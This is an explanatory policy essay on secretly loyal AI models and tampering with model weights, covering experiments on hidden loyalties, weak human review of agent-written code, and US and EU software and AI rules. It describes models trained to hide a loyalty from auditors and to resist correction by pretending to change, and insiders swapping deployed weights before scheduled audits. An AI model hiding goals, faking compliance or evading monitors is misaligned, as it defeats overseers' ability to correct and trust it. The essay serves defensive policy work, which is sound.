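The changes at ByteDance and xAI were crude enough for people to notice. Researchers worry more about an insider who gives a model a secret loyalty, so that it serves one person or group. One possible use of such a model is a coup, the subject of AXRP's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). Davidson wrote the paper "AI-Enabled Coups" with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, on how a small group could use AI to seize power. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* treats a coup as the extreme case of the same danger. It adds that company leaders can override controls and have access to versions of the model that don't refuse harmful requests, and that their jobs will be among the last that AI takes over.

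The essay argues that a secret loyalty could cause a catastrophe only if the attacker can train it reliably, the model can hide it, and the model is capable and widely used enough to act on it.

Reliable training is difficult because models often learn something broader than the trainer intended. An attacker might want a model to behave normally on 99% of questions but favour North Korea's point of view on sanctions and nuclear policy. The model might instead learn to support authoritarian governments everywhere, which would give the attack away. Something similar happened when researchers trained models on insecure code and they became broadly malicious. But planted loyalties stayed within their intended limits in two later papers that the essay cites, and its author doesn't expect this problem to stop attackers for long.

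Hiding a loyalty from outside testers already seems feasible. Forethought's research agenda describes an experiment by Lamerton and Roger (2026), who trained Qwen-2.5 models to favour a particular party under certain conditions. At realistic levels of access, auditors who could only query the models couldn't distinguish them from ordinary models. Asking the models about their loyalties never revealed them, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind of loyalty to look for. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret loyalties in government AI* describes another exercise, in which auditors found a planted goal only if they had the model's weights and training data.

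Developers can do more than outside auditors. They can read the reasoning that many models write out before answering, and they can keep a model from making notes or contacting other models in private. An employer has no comparable way to read a human spy's thoughts. According to the essay, though, this advantage may shrink as models become more capable.

Even a visible bias can be hard to interpret. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that a deployed frontier model regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to Forethought, xAI said the behaviour was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of its origins. That explanation may well be true, but deliberate loyalty to that person could have looked much the same from outside.

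The main doubt about feasibility is whether the model could plan strategically on someone's behalf. A contributor to *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* points out that this is very different from subtly favouring someone, or playing a known character when a trigger appears. The catastrophic scenarios require strategic planning, but the experiments with Qwen show only the other kind of behaviour.

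An attack may also be hard to carry out. Later training may remove a planted loyalty, as it may any backdoor, so the insider would also have to train the model to resist correction, perhaps by pretending to change. Planting the loyalty at the end of training would help only briefly, because companies keep training their models after release. The essay's author thinks this is too much work for one researcher and expects attackers to wait until AI systems can do the research for them.

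An attacker who relies on an AI system to do research has to tell it what to do, so the essay suggests that a company could monitor its employees' requests to its AI systems, which contain far less text than the systems produce. The company could also test a model for loyalty to specific people. The essay counts about 25 likely beneficiaries, such as senior officials and AI executives, and between 500 and 2,000 if every insider with access to training is included. Models from different companies could also check each other's work, because one attacker is unlikely to have corrupted them all.

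These defences seem more promising against a researcher than against a chief executive. According to the essay, executives can bypass monitoring, so their requests are the most likely to be missing from the logs. An automated test can easily cover a list of 2,000 names, but it also has to recreate the situation in which the loyalty would show. Cross-checking needs several companies with models of similar ability, but the author thinks one company is more likely than not to pull ahead of the rest.

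### Protecting weights from changes as well as theft

Security specialists distinguish confidentiality (keeping information secret) from integrity (keeping it unaltered) and availability (keeping a service running). Banerjee and Aarne argue that AI companies have neglected integrity. Outages cost money immediately, so companies have good reason to prevent them. The research organization RAND has published a detailed report on the theft of weights, with a threat model and a framework for defence. Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent for tampering.

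Protection against theft doesn't automatically prevent tampering. A thief needs to read the weights and transfer a very large file out of the company, so the company can limit outgoing traffic and watch for big transfers. Those measures don't detect an engineer overwriting a checkpoint, because nothing leaves the company. However, overwriting requires permission to write. Many researchers need to read weights for their work, but few need to replace the copy that customers use, so a company could restrict writing much more tightly than reading.

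Banerjee and Aarne recommend access controls, tamper-proof logs, programmes to detect insider threats, audits of the data, examination of the weights and monitoring of the model in use. They consider all of these significantly underdeveloped. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* also expresses doubt that AI companies have the necessary monitoring and logging in place.

AI companies' disclosures about their controls are voluntary and patchy, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research. People still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for "certain decisions" as AI takes over more of its research, but has not said which ones.

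Some companies have expressed interest in letting outside evaluators work inside them, but such access can be limited. In the most extensive independent assessment so far, the research organization METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Most of the decisive evidence was redacted, and a planned check of how much computing power went to safety work was dropped partway through. METR wasn't looking for tampering, but an evaluator who was would need more access, because auditors in the planted-goal exercise failed without the weights and training data.

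### The second person when AI writes the code

Two-person review is harder to apply when an AI system writes the changes. Pistillo and colleagues report that by November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase. In August, about 30,000 AI agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks with some independence) were doing research and engineering work at the company at any one time.

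Suppose an engineer asks Claude to rewrite the script that converts approved weights for the company's servers. Claude writes 400 lines, another copy of Claude reviews them and finds no problem, and the engineer approves the change. The record lists an author, a reviewer and an approver, but the engineer is the only person involved. If the engineer asked for something harmful, nobody else has had a chance to object.

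SLSA exempts a robot from review only if no single person can influence it. An engineer who writes an agent's instructions influences it, so any change the agent makes should count as the engineer's own, and a different person should have to approve it. If one agent starts another, the second agent's changes should count as those of whoever gave the first instruction, so the company needs a record of who that was.

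A second copy of Claude is still useful as a reviewer, since it may catch mistakes that a tired colleague would miss. But it has the same weights as the copy that wrote the change, so any tampering with those weights affects both, and even untampered copies may have the same blind spots. A model from another company would be more independent, but it couldn't be held responsible for approving a bad change, and the engineer might be able to influence it too.

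People already review little of the agents' activity. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week. AI systems filter and summarize these, and people then read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues estimate from the flagging rate that the agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. OpenAI escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding sessions for human review.

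These figures cover monitoring for misbehaviour, not how many code changes an engineer reads before merging them. But companies have reported that teams may accept changes they don't fully understand. People also tend to approve what an AI system recommends. In one trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, each participant's AI agent had been secretly told to favour one option, and participants chose that option 86% of the time.

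AI companies are under pressure to reduce human review. Anthropic reports that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person, so each approval the company removes speeds up the work. Delays in stopping an agent can also be dangerous. In an incident at OpenAI in September 2026, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

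Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring how well reviewers catch problems. A company would secretly insert known flaws, such as a code change containing a backdoor, and count how many got past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. US airports test security staff in a similar way by adding images of fake weapons to their X-ray screens. Apollo already runs such tests on AI companies' automated monitors, so it has an interest in the idea, but the human reviewers have had no comparable public test. The results would probably overstate reviewers' usual performance somewhat, because reviewers who suspect a test pay closer attention.

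A company with tens of thousands of agents could not have a second person read everything they write. It could reserve human review for the much smaller number of changes that affect which model reaches customers: changes to the conversion and release scripts, the system prompt, the list of approved hashes, the data for the last stages of training, and the review rules. An agent could still write any of these changes, but two people who can each explain the change would have to approve it, and the agents' accounts would not have permission to put it into effect.

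## Government software rules after SolarWinds and their use for AI releases

AI companies mostly choose their own controls against tampering and can weaken any that become inconvenient. A government can make such controls compulsory. The United States tried this with its software suppliers after the SolarWinds attackers got into nine federal agencies. It required suppliers to sign a statement about how they developed their products, and later planned to check those statements. By early 2026 it had dropped both the plan and the government-wide requirement to sign.

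### From an executive order to a signed form

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2021), on 12 May 2021. An executive order directs government agencies rather than companies, so this one worked through purchasing, by requiring suppliers that wanted federal customers to follow secure development practices. The order directed the standards agency NIST to write guidance and listed what it should cover. Several items concerned the steps between source and release, including separate build environments, trusted source code, and provenance. Suppliers would also have to show purchasers supporting records on request.

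NIST's main response was the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), a catalogue of practices it issued on 4 February 2022 (White House Office of Management and Budget [OMB], 2022). One practice is to give buyers a way to check that a release is genuine, such as a hash or a signature.

In September 2022, OMB's *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (memo M-22-18) limited agencies to outside software whose producers attested to following NIST's guidance. CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, released a common attestation form almost 18 months later, in March 2024. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026), OMB encouraged agencies to use this form but didn't require it.

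The form, which CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024) reproduces, was noticeably softer than the order:

| Subject | Executive Order 14028 | Form of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Build systems | "administratively separate build environments" | "Separating and protecting each environment" used for development and building |
| Source code | Tools "ensuring the integrity of the code" | "a good-faith effort to maintain trusted source code supply chains" |
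| Provenance | "accurate and up-to-date" records, with recurring audits | Provenance "to the greatest extent feasible" |
| Evidence | Supporting records when a purchaser asks | None, unless the supplier submits an outside assessment |

### What the signatory promised

The supplier's chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, signed the form. Earlier versions had not let the chief executive delegate this, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Finalizes Secure Software Development Self Attestation Form*. The signer attested that "to the best of my knowledge" the company consistently followed the listed practices. The form had no space for a file's hash. A single form could cover every product the company made, and it stayed binding for later versions until the company announced a change.

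The form was therefore a promise about a company's general practices and contained no information about any particular installer. A SolarWinds executive who believed the company followed those practices could have signed it honestly in the spring of 2020, while SUNSPOT was altering Orion on the build server. Separate environments and constant monitoring might have made the break-in harder. But the form didn't require a second build, and SolarWinds' later system of parallel builds goes well beyond what the form required.

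No one routinely checked suppliers' attestations, but OMB allowed agencies to require an outside assessment for critical products and to request supporting records "as needed". A supplier could also choose to submit an assessment by an approved firm instead of having an executive sign the attestation. Suppliers that couldn't attest to every practice could list the gaps, explain how they were limiting the risk, and submit a plan for closing them. If the agency was satisfied, it could use the software, but it had to keep the list from the public. Confidentiality was sensible because a list of weaknesses would help attackers, but it also meant that other customers couldn't learn about the gaps.

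A wilfully false statement could be a crime under the general federal law against lying to the government. Prosecutors would have to show that the signatory knew the statement was false, and phrases such as "good-faith effort" make that harder. If an insider had secretly altered the build, the statement might be false without the signatory knowing.

### The SEC's case against SolarWinds

A company can also be sued over its public security claims. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and its head of information security, Timothy Brown. It accused them of overstating the company's security and understating known risks. Much of the case concerned a statement on SolarWinds' website about its passwords, access controls and development practices.

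In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the SEC's claims, including those about what SolarWinds disclosed after the attack, but let the fraud claims over the website statement go ahead. In November 2025 the SEC permanently dropped the rest of the case before trial.

The case therefore ended with no finding of fraud against SolarWinds or Brown and no penalty. The 2024 ruling still suggests that a specific public claim about security can be risky if the company's own documents contradict it. The SEC had internal messages and presentations to compare with the website because investigators had spent years on a famous attack. A false claim about an attack nobody has noticed is much less likely to be investigated this closely.

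### Checkable evidence, ordered and cancelled

Four days before leaving office, Biden signed Executive Order 14144, which would have given CISA a way to test suppliers' statements. Suppliers would submit machine-readable attestations along with "high-level artifacts to validate those attestations", meaning supporting records rather than the software itself (Federal Register, 2025). CISA would check every attestation for completeness and continuously validate a sample. The National Cyber Director, a White House official, would publish the results with the suppliers' names and could refer failures to the Attorney General.

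The order didn't specify what the supporting records had to contain. A summary of a company's access rules would be much weaker evidence than a signed provenance record for each release. Even with only the summary, an outsider would have looked at something besides the signature.

None of this was due to start at once, because the government first had to change its contracting rules. If every office had used all the time allowed, CISA's sampling programme would have been ready after about 180 days. After 141 days, President Trump deleted the whole scheme in his order of 6 June 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025). The order kept the instruction to NIST to update the SSDF, but removed the instructions to put the updated practices into OMB's rules and CISA's form.

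The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) said the earlier rules had "prioritized compliance checklists over genuine security investments". OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), memo M-26-05 of 23 January 2026, used almost the same words when it rescinded M-22-18 and its 2023 update, and said the old policy had also neglected insecure hardware. Each agency now decides what assurance it needs. It may still use the form and may require suppliers to provide a software bill of materials (a list of a product's components). Neither the June order nor the memo repealed Executive Order 14028, but agencies no longer have a common duty to collect attestations.

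People in the industry disagreed about how burdensome the attestation was. Steve Lipner, who directs SAFECode, an industry group for secure software development, writes in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that the group didn't find it especially burdensome and had mainly been concerned that the form covered only part of the SSDF. CISA estimated that filling in the form would take three hours and 20 minutes, though meeting the requirements could take much longer.

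The White House's criticism of checklists is fair when applied to the 2024 form, which a supplier could sign without producing any evidence. The January 2025 order was meant to correct that weakness, but the government cancelled it before CISA had checked any samples under it. The episode shows that a paperwork requirement is politically fragile, but it offers no evidence on whether checking would have worked.

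### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 sets legal requirements for software and connected devices sold to any buyer, not only to governments. Manufacturers must protect programs and settings against unauthorized modification, distribute updates securely, handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period, and keep technical documentation that authorities can demand.

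Most manufacturers assess their own products' compliance. More sensitive types of product, such as firewalls, need an outside assessment, and some others need one unless the manufacturer follows recognized standards. Most products are therefore still self-attested, but the attestation is backed by documents and a regulator can order a product off the market. Breaking the main requirements can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Giving authorities misleading information carries a separate fine of up to €5 million or 1% of turnover.

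Under the EU Cyber Resilience Act as adopted, manufacturers had to start reporting serious incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities on 11 September 2026, and most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. The Act doesn't require a second build or published provenance, so a company could comply and still miss an implant like SUNSPOT. It covers hosted services only when a product depends on them to work, so a chatbot that people reach through a website would mostly be outside it.

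### NIST's additions for AI models

In July 2024, NIST published SP 800-218A, which adapts its secure software development framework for AI developers. It keeps the ordinary software practices and adds some for the files that make up a model. SP 800-218A recommends that developers protect training data and weights from unauthorized changes as well as theft. Before using data for training or testing, they should confirm its source and look for signs of poisoning. They should also track the provenance of a model and its components, and provide hashes or signatures that let others verify a release.

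A company that followed all of SP 800-218A would have many of the records needed to show that it shipped the model it evaluated. However, SP 800-218A is guidance, and no agency checks whether developers follow it. The common federal form never included its additions. SP 800-218A also doesn't require a company to give outsiders evidence of which weights its servers have loaded.

### What the AI laws require

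California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes close to addressing tampering. It requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must also publish a report summarizing their risk assessments.

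A developer could meet these duties without recording a hash. The report identifies a model by name, and the protection clause covers only unauthorized changes, so it might not cover a swap that leadership approved. It is also somewhat unclear whether the weights of a model already serving customers are "unreleased". SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It also protects certain employees who report dangers, and they may be the people most likely to notice a substitution.

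New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's law. It requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and creates a state office to oversee those developers. It doesn't appear to require proof that the deployed weights are the ones covered by the published assessment.

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most capable ones must evaluate them and protect them with adequate cybersecurity. Many follow a voluntary code of practice, which describes one way to comply. Under the code, developers send the EU's AI Office a report on each model and update the report if a change undermines their case that the model is safe. The code's security commitments mainly address theft, unauthorized access and unauthorized release, but also cover insider threats and checking training data for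 tampering.

None of this includes a routine comparison between the evaluated model and the deployed one. But the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself and request access to it, including its source code. An investigator could use that power to request both model files and compare their hashes, but would first need a reason to investigate.

### The White House accord

In June 2026 President Trump set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine the most capable models before their public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Such a scheme gives the government a practical reason to check that the released model matches the one its testers examined, because the public gets a separate file later.

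Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The accord doesn't address tampering between review and release, and Trump described its approach as "self-policing". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four commitments. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team confirm that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

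These controls aim to ensure that the companies' "technology behaves as intended". An engineer's unauthorized change would clearly violate that standard, but a model that the chief executive had secretly made loyal to themselves would behave as the chief executive intended. The auditor likewise assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", which leaves the choice of controls to the company.

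Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it doesn't define who may conduct an assessment, what makes them independent, or how they should handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls, or agree on a scope that left out the biggest risks, and still get a favourable report. Desai's company sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter standards, but the gap is plain from the accord's wording. In 2025, California legislators took up part of the same problem in AB 1405, a bill that proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

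The companies have since agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have the board committee meet by then. These dates come from a White House statement about a meeting on 3 December 2026, as summarized in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The summary does not mention comparing evaluated and deployed models.

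### When the chief executive is the suspect

These rules offer three templates for a law on model releases: a signed statement from the developer, an independent audit, and evidence that a computer can check. Suppose evaluators finish testing a model on 1 March, and on 10 March the chief executive has two trusted engineers load a different version onto the servers that government customers use. The new version gives slightly worse advice whenever this helps the chief executive's business.

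A law based on self-attestation would have the chief executive sign a statement that the deployed model is the evaluated one. A chief executive who had already decided to deceive customers would probably sign it. The statement could still be useful later, because it would be a specific claim that investigators could prove false by comparing the evaluated and deployed model files. The law could also require signatures from the engineers who run the servers. The chief executive would then need them to risk prosecution too, and one of them might refuse or report the deception.

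An independent auditor could check more than the signatures, but would need the right access at the right time. If the auditor arrives on an agreed date, the engineers can put the evaluated model back the night before. Retesting every three months, as a commercial scheme described by Desai does for AI agents, would allow the same swap. Unannounced visits and logs that the company can't edit would help.

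The auditor may learn more by examining who has the power to make a swap, because two engineers can restore a file in minutes, but a chief executive's power to override the approval rules is harder to hide for a year. The auditor also needs protection from the person under suspicion. If the chief executive can choose the auditor, limit the scope or end the contract, an unwelcome finding may never reach anyone who will act on it. Reporting to the directors is better if they really are independent, and reporting directly to a regulator seems safer still.

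With machine-checkable evidence, an outside body would hold the hashes of the approved weights, and each server would send that body a signed record of the weights it had loaded. If the system worked, the outside body could notice the swap within minutes on 10 March, without relying on the chief executive's word.

As with provenance, whoever controls the signing key can issue false records. So the key would have to be in hardware that the company can't easily open or reprogram, and an outsider would have to inspect how the servers use it. The leaders could also send government customers to servers that weren't on the list. To prevent that, either the outside body would need a complete inventory of servers, or customers' software would have to refuse any service that can't supply a valid record.

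Combining the templates would address some of these weaknesses. The machine records could provide continuous evidence, the auditor could check that they cover every server, and the signed statement could make evading them a crime. The chief executive would then have to corrupt several people and systems, some of them outside the company. The combination still wouldn't detect a loyalty trained into the model before 1 March.

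A federal agency could try a modest version without a new law. A footnote in OMB's 2026 memo tells agencies that ask a cloud platform for a bill of materials to specify that it must cover the system running in production. An agency buying a hosted model could use the same contract clause to ask for hashes of the running weights, prompt and adapters. The agency would at first have to trust the hashes the supplier reported, but a later inspection could reveal that they were false.

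### Cost, secrecy and box-ticking

Hashing a file and filing the result is cheap, but an audit by people who understand both models and company controls is expensive. Desai warns that smaller developers could be unable to afford one. This is a good reason to set a size threshold, as California does by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but a weak reason to exempt the largest companies.

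A bigger practical problem is that companies constantly adjust prompts, filters and serving software, and requiring a full evaluation after each change would delay urgent fixes. The rule could instead require the company to record every change immediately and explain whether the earlier evaluation results still apply. New weights would need new tests, but a corrected spelling mistake in a prompt would not. Someone outside the company would have to review a sample of these decisions, since an executive could describe a harmful change as minor.

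Companies also have good reasons to keep their weights, training methods and security weaknesses secret, and every inspector with access could leak them. Secrecy is a poor objection to filing a hash, which reveals practically nothing about the weights, but a stronger one to letting outsiders inspect servers or repeat a conversion. Inspectors could work on the company's premises and publish only whether the files matched, much as agencies kept suppliers' lists of gaps private.

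The box-ticking objection applies to all three templates. An auditor can complete a checklist without asking who can override the controls, and a server can send valid records for a model that nobody tested properly. A regulator could reduce this danger with the kind of secret test that Pistillo and colleagues propose for code reviewers. The regulator could have a company load a harmless but unapproved model on one server and see whether the staff who monitor the records notice.
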